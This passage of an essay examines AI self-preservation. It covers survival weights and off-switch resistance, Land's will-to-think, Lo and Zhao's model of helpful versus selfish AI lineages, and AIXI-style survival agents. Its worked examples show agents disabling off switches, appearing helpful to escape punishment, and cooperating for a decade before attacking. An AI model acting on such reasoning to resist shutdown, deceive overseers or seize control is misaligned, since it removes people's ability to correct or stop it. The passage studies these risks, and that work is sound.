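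Suppose the agent's chance of success is 0.90, and people offer to replace it with a system whose chance is 0.95. If it refuses, it survives and gets 0.90 + *w*. If it accepts, it gets 0.95. An agent with *w* = 0 accepts, because the task is more likely to succeed without it, but an agent with *w* above 0.05 refuses.

A small weight on survival matters less if resisting shutdown harms the task. If disabling the off switch would reduce the agent's chance of success to 0.80, the agent will do it only if *w* is above 0.15. But if *w* is greater than 1, the agent will resist however much this reduces the chance of success, because *G* can never fall by more than 1. It would rather survive and be certain to fail than let a replacement that was certain to succeed take over. Survival is then the agent's highest good, even though the task still has some weight.

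After the task is complete, *G* is 1 whether or not the agent survives. An agent with *w* = 0 therefore has no reason to keep running, while an agent with any positive *w* does, as long as this doesn't endanger the finished work.

The same addition can defeat the off-switch argument. Suppose the household robot gets a bonus of 15 if it is still running at the end. Painting at once is now worth 2 + 15 = 17. Waiting is worth 6 + 0.6 × 15 = 15, because there is a 40% chance that the owner will switch the robot off. So the robot disables the switch and starts painting. Any bonus above 10 has this effect, because painting at once and waiting lead to different results only if the owner would hate the kitchen, and the robot then weighs its bonus against the 10 points of harm to her. Making the robot less sure of her tastes doesn't change this comparison, so uncertainty no longer stops it from disabling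 the switch.

One could also make *w* negative. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) discusses giving an AI system the primary goal of being shut down and a useful task as a secondary goal, which it pursues only if it fails at the first. If the system became capable enough to overcome its restraints, it would use that ability to turn itself off. But the paper raises the risk that the system might first make major changes to the world to ensure that its shutdown plan didn't fail. Even an agent that wanted to be off would then have an instrumental reason to stay on for a while.

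### When the instrumental motive disappears

In at least four situations, an agent with *w* = 0 has no reason to resist shutdown. The numbers below are made up to illustrate how an agent with *w* = 0.2 would behave in them.

| Situation | *G* if the agent stays on | *G* if it shuts down | Agent with *w* = 0 | Agent with *w* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has finished the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | Indifferent | Stays on (1.20 against 1.00) |
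| A better substitute is ready | 0.90 | 0.95 | Shuts down | Stays on (1.10 against 0.95) |
| People it trusts say that it has misunderstood the task | 0.50 | 0.65 | Shuts down | Stays on (0.70 against 0.65) |
| Staying on uses up resources that the task needs | 0.70 | 0.85 | Shuts down | Stays on (0.90 against 0.85) |

In the first situation, an agent can rarely be certain that it has finished. Bostrom imagined one whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count and test them again and again, using more and more resources to become slightly surer. Each check is worth less than the last, but if the agent has nothing better to do, it will go on checking. Its reason to survive therefore shrinks without disappearing. If it is 99.9% sure that it has succeeded, survival can improve its chances of success by at most 0.001, so even a tiny harm to the task, or a tiny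 preference for obeying people, would be enough to make it stop. The part of its motive that comes from *w* doesn't shrink as it becomes surer.

The second situation depends on what the agent considers better. People often replace a system because they want something different from what it is doing. If the chess robot's replacement will play checkers, the replacement has no chance of playing good chess, and a chess robot with *w* = 0 will resist. Bostrom argued that for software agents, which can make exact copies of themselves, the survival of a particular copy may matter less than the survival of something with the same goals. Such an agent might readily accept a successor that shared its goals but strongly resist any attempt to change them.

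An agent that resists shutdown halfway through a task, with no substitute available, could want survival for its own sake or as a means of finishing the task. To tell which, we would have to see whether it still resists after the task is done or when a good replacement is available. Asking the agent may not help. *SurvAIval* (2026), a recent set of tests on language models, treats the reasons models give as separate from what they do.

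The difference also affects how people might fix the problem. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Chin argues that if an agent resists because of its task and circumstances, designers should change those, for example by giving it different goals, information or permitted actions, or by supervising it more closely. If the agent wants survival only as a means, it may be enough to give it tasks that end, or a successor it has reason to trust. These measures would do little about a large *w*, so designers would have to change what the agent values.

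### Are instrumental goals friendlier?

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, went further and argued that instrumental goals are safer by nature. They imagined someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. She doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, but she does mind if it melts while she is buying cocoa powder, because she still needs it. A goal she pursues as a means, such as buying the cocoa powder, comes with implicit limits, since she mustn't ruin the other things her plan depends on.

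A chef who bakes a cake because he wants the restaurant to succeed will leave enough eggs for the other chefs and put them where everyone can find them. He will also keep plates and counters clean, because almost any dish requires them. Wentworth and Lorell suggested building AI systems that pursue goals only as means, with no final goal. Such a system would avoid interfering with things most agents need for their plans and would make its own actions easy to understand. They hoped this would make it corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down.

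Their argument has some force when applied to survival. An agent that wants to survive so that it can run a hospital won't take electricity from the ventilators, because that would defeat its purpose. An agent that values survival for its own sake has no such reason to spare them. But the hospital agent might still take electricity from the school next door. Wentworth and Lorell admitted that their chef might be perfectly willing to harm a taxi driver in another city, and they relied on the hope that most agents need much the same things.

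The AI researcher Max Harms objected in the comments on Wentworth and Lorell's post that the chefs cooperate because they all want the same restaurant to succeed. He predicted that a system with only instrumental goals would convert the universe into batteries, computers and robots, which are useful for almost anything, and saw no reason it would respect agents with other final goals. Wentworth replied that the system would do this only where it didn't interfere with other agents' plans, and would let those agents use the batteries. Harms came to like the idea more, but still suspected that the limits would be either too easy to get around or so strict that the system could hardly act.

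Another commenter observed that a chef's care for his kitchen does little to keep it liveable for cockroaches. This seems right, and it suggests that an agent's instrumental goals will protect others only if it already cares about them or needs them. A different commenter said the argument fails in law enforcement and war, where the aim is to interfere with someone else's plans. An agent that expects people to shut it down may see itself in a similar position.

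An instrumental motive can also be as strong as a final one. Suppose people want to switch off an agent without replacing it, so that its chance of success would fall from 0.90 to zero. Even with *w* = 0, it would rather fight and keep a 1% chance of success than give in. A modest task eventually ends, but Bostrom describes an agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi, which it can never finish. People are unlikely to offer it a successor that cares as much about pi, and it has no reason to trust their corrections, since they want something else. It also has reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate threats to itself. Bostrom noted that such an agent might cooperate with people for as long as this produced the most digits, and destroy the human species as soon as it expected to calculate more by doing so.

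## If almost every goal requires survival, is survival the real final goal?

Omohundro and Bostrom regarded survival, resources and greater capability as means to almost any goal. Nick Land, a British philosopher best known for his writing on capitalism and technology, thinks these are the only real ends.

### Land's will-to-think

Land argued against the orthogonality thesis, which Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* defines as the claim that "there can exist arbitrarily intelligent agents pursuing any kind of goal", including making paperclips. The blogger Malcolm Pollack (2017), in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes Land's main reply, that the drives Omohundro described "exhaust the domain of real purposes".

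Land gave a historical reason for this: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." He meant that whatever creatures now want for its own sake began as a means to something else and then grew out of proportion. He also argued that an intelligence that puts everything into its own growth will outcompete one that has to serve an outside purpose, so in the long run only the first kind will be left.

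Survival is one of Omohundro's drives, but Land put the growth of intelligence above it. He called the desire for this growth the "will-to-think", and defended it by changing a thought experiment. In the original, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses, because he can foresee the murders and doesn't want them to happen. Land's pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also change his values in ways he couldn't understand until he had taken it. Land thought Gandhi should take this pill, because there is nothing we trust more than intelligence to guide us to the right thing.

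Someone whose final good was her own survival would have a strong reason to refuse the pill. The very clever person who existed afterward might care about nothing she cares about now, and she might not count this as surviving. Land accepted the same risk for humanity and, as Pollack notes, dismissed specifically human priorities as "monkey business". Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin started from survival and came to include growth in the ultimate good. Land also valued growth, but without much concern for what it replaced.

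Gandhi also has more than two options. A critic on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, suggested that he could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out which changes to his values he would accept. Land had already argued that anyone who stops to think about the pill has sided with thinking. But a person can think hard about a drug with unknown effects and still decide not to take it. And if intelligence guides us to the right thing, then the right thing is something other than intelligence.

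### Useful for everything

Agents with different goals may all need Omohundro's drives, but that doesn't make the drives their real goal, any more than our need for oxygen makes oxygen the final good.

Land's history doesn't close this gap. Even if friendship began as a means of staying alive, people now risk their lives for their friends, so it has become an end that can conflict with survival. If this has happened often, the original drives can't be the only real purposes. Pollack thought Land might be right about the history but drew nearly the opposite lesson. If nature contains no higher purpose, he wrote, he can choose any goals he likes, and he might choose the health, harmony and happiness of human societies.

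The argument from competition is harder to answer. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* applies it to survival, arguing that an AI without the "overhead" of making useless paperclips would become "much better at existing" than its rivals and eventually displace them. Suppose two AIs start with the same resources and earn the same return on what they reinvest, but one reinvests everything while the other spends 1% of its resources on paperclips every year. The second will be 37% as large as the first after a century, and less than 1% as large after five centuries.

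But the rival could wait. A patient paperclip maker would reinvest everything for 500 years, keep pace with its competitor throughout, and then turn everything it owned into paperclips. Until then, nobody could tell from their growth which of the two wanted growth for its own sake. (If the competition never ended, the patient one might never get to make its paperclips, and its final goal would make no difference to the world.)

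Even if Land is right about what wins, it doesn't follow that the winner is good, for the reason Hume gave. The philosopher Reza Negarestani makes this point in his openly polemical essay *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (Triple Ampersand, 2025). He writes of Land's approach, "Whatever survives is taken to deserve survival." He also objects that selection isn't a neutral test, because people can change the environment it operates in. A factory that dumps its waste in the river may drive out cleaner competitors where dumping is free but go bankrupt where fines are high. Selection can also favor coordination and mutual dependence, so Land isn't justified in treating one harsh form of competition as the way the world must be.

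### What the two sides disagree about

In 2025 a blogger called lumpenspace posted a collection of Land's writings on LessWrong. One critic there complained that believers in orthogonality had always accepted that nearly all agents share certain drives, and that Land kept pointing to these drives without ever explaining why an AI would give up its other goals. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), lumpenspace tried to explain why one would.

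In the essay, lumpenspace concedes that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist. But lumpenspace denies that we should expect real AI systems to stay devoted to such a simple goal while they improve themselves and compete with others. Staying devoted puts a system at a disadvantage. As its understanding of physics changes, it has to keep working out what "paperclip" means in the new terms. It also has to keep treating paperclips as its final goal after learning that this goal was an accident of training, and refuse changes that would make it more adaptable. A system that aims directly at becoming more capable avoids these disadvantages.

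This is a reasonable answer to the case of the patient paperclip maker, but it depends on what share of its resources the paperclip maker loses this way each year, and nobody knows whether that is closer to 1% or 0.01%. At 1%, it will fall far behind its rival within a few centuries. At 0.01%, it will still be 95% as large as its rival after 500 years, and will take almost 7,000 years to fall to half its rival's size.

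Lumpenspace also takes human history as evidence that goals broaden as minds improve. An urge to explore the next valley grew into mapping the oldest light in the universe, and a desire for status led people to build rockets and to ruin their lives over chess. These are good examples of goals changing, but they don't show that all goals move towards intelligence or survival, since someone who ruins her life over chess has moved away from both.

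Several critics replied that the essay attacks a claim nobody makes. They said the orthogonality thesis is about which minds someone could design, and that of course competition makes some goals more common than others. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* helps explain the confusion. It argues that people defend the modest claim that any goal could go with any level of intelligence, then reason as if they had shown that we should expect almost no relationship between the two. Arbital also states a strong form of the thesis, that an agent pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. The disadvantages that lumpenspace describes would be such a difficulty, so the essay does conflict with the strong form.

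The thesis fails for very simple minds. A commenter on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* pointed out that some goals don't fit into an overly simple model of the world. A thermostat, for example, can't want to end poverty. But a superintelligence can easily understand paperclips, so this exception doesn't support Land's argument.

Critics also doubted that the most intelligent competitor would win. One reader of lumpenspace's essay pointed to ants, which thrive because they are closely adapted to their surroundings. Small AI agents that could copy themselves with very few resources and steal useful tricks from one another might beat much smarter ones by being "fast, numerous, and varied". Others added that thinking uses energy, so competition should eliminate any intelligence that isn't useful enough to justify the energy it uses. The winners might be simple probes that spread through space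 and consume whatever they find. Lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That is probably true of ants, but a program that copies itself every few minutes could adapt much faster. If the critics are right, competition rewards persistence without much intelligence, which would fit Mautner's measure of life (if the probes were alive) better than Land's hopes.

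A single AI might also take control early, while it still had a foolish goal such as making paperclips, and then prevent any further competition. Lumpenspace calls this the strongest argument for the other side, and replies that such an AI would still need intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and anticipate new threats. But an AI could need intelligence for all of this and still want only to make paperclips.

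The two sides disagree less about the danger than about what would be lost. When a reader worried that a self-aware AI would put its own survival before ours, lumpenspace agreed that peaceful coexistence was unlikely. But lumpenspace thinks a universe full of growing minds could be valuable without any humans in it. Some of the critics also want more intelligence, though mainly because of what humans would do with it.

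### When competition favors helpful AI

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition among developers would favor AI systems that behave selfishly, including by preserving themselves. Natural selection requires only that things vary, that they pass on their traits and that some traits spread better than others. AI systems meet these conditions because developers try many designs and build on the ones that succeed. This can favor self-preservation even if nobody intends it. For example, if one assistant is slightly better than another at persuading customers not to cancel it, more copies of it will be running next year.

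Things can persist without trying to. Chickens are by far the most numerous birds on Earth because people breed them for food. An AI model that shuts down whenever its users ask might likewise spread further than one that resists, because customers would prefer it. Which kind of model spreads further depends largely on who controls the copying.

Lo and Zhao (2026) model this mathematically in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. AI systems in the model belong to lineages of copies that share the same training and infrastructure. Each copy either spends a fraction *c* of its resources on helping humans, which Lo and Zhao call alignment, or spends everything on making more copies. In each cycle of training and deployment, a shock, such as a failure of the shared infrastructure, hits the whole lineage at once with probability *p*. The copies then need humans to restore them, unless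 they can restore themselves. Humans restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*.

If people can't tell the two apart (*s* = 1/2), competition eliminates helping. A thriving human population may be good for every lineage, but the selfish ones enjoy this benefit without paying for it. If people can tell them apart well enough, helping works like insurance. It slows a lineage's growth in normal times but brings more rescues after a shock, and a lineage that loses nearly everything in one shock can take many good cycles to recover. The share of helpful behavior that gives a lineage the fastest long-run growth is

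share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1)

where *h* is the lineage's capacity to restore itself, divided by the humans' capacity to restore it. (A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1.) Suppose that the chance of a shock is 2% per cycle and that helping costs 10% of a copy's resources.

| How often humans judge correctly (*s*) | Self-repair relative to human repair (*h*) | Share of helpful behavior |
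|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 4% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0% |

Rescue alone therefore supports only a little helpfulness in this example, and none once a lineage can do about a fifth as much as humans can to restore itself. Rewards in normal times work much better. If humans reward copies as accurately as they restore them, competition favors complete alignment whenever the reward, multiplied by 2*s* − 1, at least equals what a copy gives up by helping. At 95% accuracy, a reward worth about 11% of a copy's normal earnings would be enough.

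These conditions may not last. A lineage can use some of its resources to repair itself, and once self-repair takes fewer resources than helping humans for the same protection, the fastest-growing lineage stops helping altogether. A growing AI population also has to share whatever repairs humans can provide. Checking which systems deserve a reward takes effort, so people may leave the checking to others.

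Punishment has a limit too. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, people reduce the number of new copies a system can make if they judge it selfish. If the reduction is less than about 12%, selfishness is still an advantage. If it is more than about 56%, systems do better by only appearing helpful, because people sometimes punish honest ones by mistake.

Partial alignment may also not be enough for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, varying only the timing of the shocks. In 52% of them, the AI systems became helpful enough within ten human generations to keep the human population growing. When AI systems can't repair themselves at all, the human population never dies out in the model, because a decline in humans leaves the AI systems more exposed to the next shock.

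Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the quantities are hard to estimate. They also assume that the copies in a lineage act independently, and that helpful AI makes the human population grow while selfish AI makes it shrink. Still, the model is a good argument against the idea that competition must produce selfish machines. It is less reassuring about what happens after AI systems stop needing us. A lineage that cared about people would keep using some of its resources to help them, and lineages that didn't care would outgrow it, much as Land predicted.

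The model doesn't show whether survival would become anyone's final goal. Lo and Zhao define alignment by what systems do, so a lineage that helps people because it cares about them counts as no more aligned than one that helps them in order to be rescued.

### Joining the winning side

Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, treats the kind of future Land predicted as a goal. Its supporters want technology, and AI in particular, to advance as fast as possible. Some early advocates argued from physics that life and intelligence spread because they capture and use energy well, and that people should help them spread.

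*Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* sets Land beside the investor Marc Andreessen, whose "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" called for deliberate effort to ensure that "the techno-capital upward spiral continues forever". That is a wish for something to persist, but the thing is a process, and it could continue without any of the people now taking part in it. (Andreessen also argued that technology makes people better off, which is a more ordinary reason to want it.)

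The article describes the thought behind this mood as a question: if an AI takeover is inevitable, why not join it? But if it is inevitable, it will happen whether or not anyone joins. If joining would make it more likely, people still have some influence over the outcome, and they need a better reason to help than the prediction that the takeover will succeed.

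## What would an artificial agent do if survival were its only goal?

Whether or not competition favors agents that want only to survive, a programmer could build one on purpose. Several researchers have defined such agents mathematically and worked out how they would behave.

Most of this work starts from AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in the early 2000s. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation, part of which is a reward. Its environment is unknown, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. It gives shorter programs more weight, drops any program that its observations contradict, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could carry out this calculation in full, but researchers can use AIXI to study what an agent with unlimited intelligence would do to pursue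 a given goal.

### An agent that protects its code

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, gave AIXI other goals and let it rewrite its own program. At each step, their survival agent scores

*u* = 1 if its program is the same as at the start, and *u* = 0 otherwise

and it tries to make its total over a fixed number of future steps as large as possible. What has to survive is the exact text of the program, so an upgrade that made the agent cleverer would count as death.

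They tested their agents with the "Simpleton Gambit". A scientist you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you blissfully happy for ever but as intelligent as a stone. There is some chance that it won't work. Suppose an agent seeks rewards between 0 and 1, earns *r* per step on average, and believes with probability *p* that the offer is genuine. Accepting is worth at least *p* per step. Refusing is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if everything goes perfectly whenever the offer is a fraud. The agent therefore accepts once

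*p* > 1/(2 − *r*)

An agent that earns 0.5 per step accepts the operation if it is more than two-thirds sure of the scientist. The survival agent always refuses, because no operation that changes its program can satisfy its goal.

In this model, only the agent could change its program, so the survival agent just had to leave the program alone. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper by Ring and Orseau from the same year, makes survival harder by letting the outside world rewrite the program too. That gives the survival agent a reason to learn about its surroundings, but only as far as it can do so safely.

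Suppose pressing a button erases the agent's program for one step before the world restores it. Once the agent is sure enough of this, it will never press the button again. If the button later starts doing something useful, such as opening a shelter, the agent won't find out. A person who avoids all doctors after one bad experience makes a similar mistake, though the agent is choosing correctly by its own standard, given what it knows.

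### Reward-seekers that become survivors

Ring and Orseau also gave their agents a "delusion box", which an agent can program to change its observations in any way before it receives them. They compared the survival agent with four others.

| Agent | What it scores points for | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Keeping its program unchanged | Only if this protects its program |
| Reward-seeking | Receiving rewards | Yes |
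| Goal-seeking | Observing that it has reached a goal | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out ways the world might be | Not consistently |

The reward-seeking agent sets the box to show the maximum reward at every step. It can then lose reward only if something changes its program and the new program stops using the box. In a simplified case, Ring and Orseau argue, the agent gets a reward of 1 exactly when its program is intact, which is how they defined the survival agent's score. The best possible reward-seeker and the best possible survival agent therefore behave the same way, even though nobody gave the reward-seeker the goal of surviving.

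The simplified case has only two possible programs, the agent's own and a simpleton's. It also lets the agent fake its reward while still seeing the rest of the world accurately. The goal-seeking agent, however, has to replace what it sees, so it can't watch for threats while using the box. Ring and Orseau expect that it might first look for a safe state in which to use the box, which it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

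Hibbard (2012) showed in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent doesn't have to end up like this. He gave the example of his dogs, which he believed were resting in the kitchen although he couldn't see or hear them. He wanted the dogs to be happy, not just to see happy dogs, so he had no reason to put on a headset that would show him happy dogs and hide how they really were. Similarly, an agent can learn a model of the world and score the state of that model instead of its raw observations. It then needs accurate observations to choose well, so it leaves the box alone.

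Hibbard demonstrated this with small examples and didn't prove it for agents in general. He also noted that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules would no longer need to observe it. Still, his examples limit what we can conclude from Ring and Orseau's result, which applies to agents whose goals concern their own inputs. A designer can try to build an agent whose goals concern something else.

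The knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to use the box either. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau explained that an agent can't learn anything by faking its observations, since it already knows what it put there. He admitted that the 2011 version could end up watching random noise forever, such as the static on an untuned television, but he and his colleagues were finishing a version without this defect. The agent also avoids death, because a dead agent learns nothing, but it values survival only as a means to knowledge. It would place very little value on a safe life in which nothing new happened.

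### The dark room

The prediction-seeking agent can succeed particularly easily by making its observations predictable. It programs the box to show a simple sequence, predicts that sequence perfectly and ignores everything else.

Critics have raised the same problem for a theory of living things. The neuroscientist Karl Friston argues that organisms persist by minimising surprise, which means avoiding observations that are improbable under their internal model of the world. If that were all they did, we would expect animals to find a dark, quiet room, where nothing surprising happens, and stay there until they starved.

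Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that what counts as surprising depends on what a creature expects. If a creature's model gives an observation probability *p*, the surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. Suppose an animal's model gives a 90% chance of eating on a given day. A day with food then produces 0.15 bits of surprise and a day without food produces 3.3 bits, so to avoid surprise, the animal should leave the dark room and look for food. Only a creature that expects darkness, as a cave fish presumably does, would stay.

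This answers the objection for animals, because evolution gave them expectations that suit the conditions in which they can live. But these expectations have to resist evidence. Someone who has eaten nothing for two weeks has good evidence that she won't eat tomorrow, and a model that learned only from experience would come to predict hunger. Her expectation of food has to persist anyway, so it functions as a desire. An engineer who wanted an artificial agent to minimise surprise would have to choose which of its expectations should resist evidence, which is about as hard as choosing its goals. If the engineer let experience set all of them, the result might well be an agent that sat in the dark.

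Survival and predictability can also conflict. Ring and Orseau point out that their prediction-seeking agent must gather information about the world to avoid threats, but it makes more prediction errors as it does so. A survival agent doesn't have this conflict. It might spend years in a dark room if the room was safe, but it would come out when its battery ran low.

### How AIXI counts death

The agent that pressed the erasing button could learn from the experience because the world brought it back. Death is usually permanent. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) represented death as the point after which an agent no longer observes or acts.

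Martin and colleagues found that AIXI's probabilities can already represent death. Some of the programs it considers stop producing observations, and no general method can identify all of them in advance, so its probabilities for the next observation may add up to less than 1. Suppose it assigns a 60% chance to a green light, a 30% chance to a red one, and no chance to anything else. They interpret the missing 10% as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die before seeing either light.

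They proved that AIXI treats this missing probability exactly like the probability of entering a state that it can never leave and in which its reward is always 0. The reward is 0 because a dead agent collects no rewards, so no designer has to choose that value.

Suppose that an agent's rewards lie between −1 and 0, and that it expects an average of −0.3 per step. Another ten steps of life are worth −3 and death is worth 0, so the agent will kill itself if it can. If we add 1 to every reward, the same ten steps are worth 7, and the agent will avoid death. Adding a constant normally doesn't change what an agent does, because it raises the value of every option by the same amount, but here the value of death stays at 0.

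If *c* is the constant, the agent's new total is

total = original rewards + *c* × (number of steps it stays alive)

Adding *c* to every reward therefore gives the agent an extra *c* for each step it survives. This has the same effect as adding the weight *w* on survival to its goal, except that someone who adds *w* presumably knows they are rewarding survival.

A smaller constant can also matter. Suppose a mining robot can either take a dangerous job, which earns a reward of 0.9 a day for ten days and then destroys it, or stand idle for 100 days and earn 0.05 a day. The job earns 9 in total and idling earns 5, so the robot takes the job. If a programmer adds 0.1 to every daily reward, perhaps to remove some negative numbers elsewhere, the job earns 10 and idling earns 15, so the robot stands idle. A day of mining still earns 0.85 more than a day of idling, but the robot now has a reason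 to preserve itself, and the programmer may not realize it.

A survival drive can come from the scale of the rewards without anyone choosing it. AIXI's rewards normally range from 0 to 1 and death counts as 0, so death is the worst thing that can happen to it. Designers can avoid this by giving death an explicit reward and shifting it along with the others, but then they have to decide how bad death should be. They also make that decision when they leave the reward at 0, though they may not realize it.

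Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested using the effect for safety. An agent whose rewards were negative would try to destroy itself once it was able to, so it might never improve itself into a superintelligence. They acknowledged that a suicidal agent would pose its own risk and that its designers would have to give it a fairly safe way to die. An agent whose primary goal is to be off presents much the same difficulty.

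They also found that AIXI becomes more confident that it is safe each time it survives a risk, even if the risk hasn't changed. Suppose it starts out thinking its surroundings are equally likely to be safe or to have a 10% chance of killing it at each step. After surviving ten steps, it puts the probability of danger at 26%, and after 50, at 0.5%. If the danger is real, its chance of dying at the next step is still 10%. AIXI can't correct this mistake, because the only evidence against it would be AIXI's own death, which it can't observe.

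AIXI may not learn from the deaths of others that it can die, as people do, because it also considers the possibility that the world is dangerous to everyone except AIXI. Every risk it survives is evidence for that possibility. But it never lowers its estimate of a danger that it avoids entirely, so, as Martin and colleagues put it, AIXI "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". For example, if it believes that jumping off a cliff would kill it, it won't jump, and so it never sees evidence that would change that belief.

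### Being many or being smart

Overconfidence of this kind would seriously handicap anything that wanted to last. A constant yearly risk of death, however small, makes eventual death certain, so something can hope to survive for ever only if its risk keeps falling. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) identified two ways to achieve this, which he called being many and being smart.

Being many means having copies. Suppose a hard drive has a 50% chance of failing each year. An archivist starts with one drive, adds another every year and replaces any that have failed, so the data is lost only if all the drives fail in the same year. The data then has a 29% chance of lasting forever. This works only if the drives fail independently. If a disaster that would destroy them all has even a tiny constant chance of happening each year, the chance of the data lasting forever is zero.

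A single system that doesn't copy itself has to be smart to survive. Eubanks represents its situation as a game. On each turn, the environment is safe, deadly or neutral, and the system must choose to act, watch or destroy itself before it knows which kind of environment it is in. Acting adds a year to its life if the environment is safe and kills it if the environment is deadly. Watching has no effect. A fire does very badly in this game because it always acts, so it goes out the first time there is nothing to burn.

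Suppose acting on odd-numbered turns has always been safe but will be deadly on turn 999. A large and varied population will lose many members on that turn, but those that happen to be observing instead of acting will survive. A single system has to predict the exception, which it can't do just by extending the pattern. Eubanks concludes that such a system would spend much of its time observing, experimenting and looking for more general theories, and would act only with great care. His game overstates the value of caution, because real machines use energy while they observe, and some disasters would destroy them even if they didn't act.

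The system also has to survive its own changes. It will eventually need to replace its parts and revise its programs, and one of these revisions might remove its rule against destroying itself. To be sure that none would, it would have to predict what each later version would do and change. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Eubanks infers that none can determine whether a self-modifying robot will eventually kill itself.

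Eubanks then proposes that every such system faces an additional risk of self-destruction equal to Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program will stop. This seems wrong, because a careful agent isn't a randomly chosen program. It could restrict itself to changes whose effects it can check, as engineers do with safety-critical software. Eubanks cites a project to build tools that would work on 99.9% of the programs people write. A survival agent would have good reason to work on such tools, and might refuse useful upgrades until it had them.

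### How much safety is enough?

An agent's appetite for safety depends a great deal on how it counts future years. If every year counts the same, its expected lifespan is 1 divided by the yearly hazard. But many agents discount the future. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, next year counts 99% as much as this year, the year after that counts 99% as much again, and so on. If the yearly hazard is *h*, the chance of still existing after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*, and adding up the discounted years gives

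value = 1/(1 − 0.99(1 − *h*))

| Yearly hazard | Value with no discounting | Value with a discount factor of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 50 years |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 67 years |
| 0.25% | 400 years | 80 years |
| 0% | Infinite | 100 years |

Without discounting, each halving of the hazard adds more than the last. The first adds 100 years and the second adds 200. With discounting, the first adds about 17 years and the second about 13, and the total can't exceed 100 years however far the agent reduces the hazard.

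These agents would therefore want very different amounts of resources. If each halving of the hazard took twice as many resources as the one before, the undiscounted agent would have as much reason to spend resources on the tenth as on the first. It would always want another backup, another power source and another site further away. The discounted agent would lose interest, because at a hazard of 0.01% a year it already has 99 of its possible 100 years. A slight chance of provoking somebody could then be enough to stop it from taking more. A fixed horizon, like the one Orseau and Ring gave their survival agent, also limits what the agent can gain.

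They would also take different risks. Suppose an agent can repeatedly halve its hazard, but each attempt might destroy it immediately. The undiscounted agent will accept any chance of destruction below 50% each time. The discounted agent will accept up to 25% for the first halving, 17% for the second and 10% for the third. The undiscounted agent may therefore be destroyed early by gambles that were sensible by its own measure, like the person in Beckstead and Thomas's example who always takes another ticket.

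Discounting makes much less difference if people are about to switch the agent off. It then stands to lose all of its 50 years, so any chance of escape is better than none. Offering to replace it with a better successor wouldn't change its mind, because it doesn't care whether the job gets done.

### Why it might cooperate or stay quiet

Even so, fighting people would often be a poor way to survive. Suppose an agent has a yearly hazard of 1%, half of it from people who might switch it off. If it attacks them and wins, its hazard falls to 0.5%, but if it loses, they destroy it. If its only alternative is to carry on as before, the undiscounted agent should attack when its chance of losing is below 50%, and the discounted agent when that chance is below 25%.

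The agent might reduce its total hazard to 0.6% without a fight by making itself so useful that people rarely want to switch it off. The undiscounted agent should then attack only if its chance of losing is below 17%, and the discounted agent only if it is below 6%. The agent has even more reason not to attack if it needs people to repair it, as the AI systems in Lo and Zhao's model did at first, because winning would then create a new danger. Anyone who wants such an agent to behave well should therefore make attacks unlikely to succeed and make cooperation safe. Threatening to switch it off whatever it does would give it more reason to attack.

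The agent might also choose not to spread through space. Eubanks considered whether a long-lived system would send out probes that could build copies of themselves from whatever they found. Probes that couldn't adapt to unfamiliar conditions might not get far, but those that could adapt could also evolve, and their descendants might come back and compete with the system that sent them. He suggested that a system concerned with its own survival might therefore not send any, which could be one reason we don't see such probes. This applies to an agent that wants one particular system to last. An agent that regarded every copy as itself would have more reason to spread, since copies far apart are unlikely to perish together.

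None of these reasons for restraint is permanent, because they all depend on the agent's odds of winning a fight. An agent that might lose this year may expect to have more computers, more money and better information in ten years. Suppose its chance of losing will fall from 40% to 5% over that time. Whether or not it discounts the future, it should cooperate for the ten years, building up an excellent safety record, and then attack.

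## Would machines be safer if they had their own survival to care about?

An agent that wants only to survive has good reason to cooperate with people until it can beat them. Some neuroscientists and AI researchers nevertheless want to build machines that care about their own survival, because they think a machine with nothing to lose has no basis for caring about anyone else. Critics think this would create the most dangerous kind of AI, and one of them wants machines that place no value on their own existence.

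### Machines with something to lose

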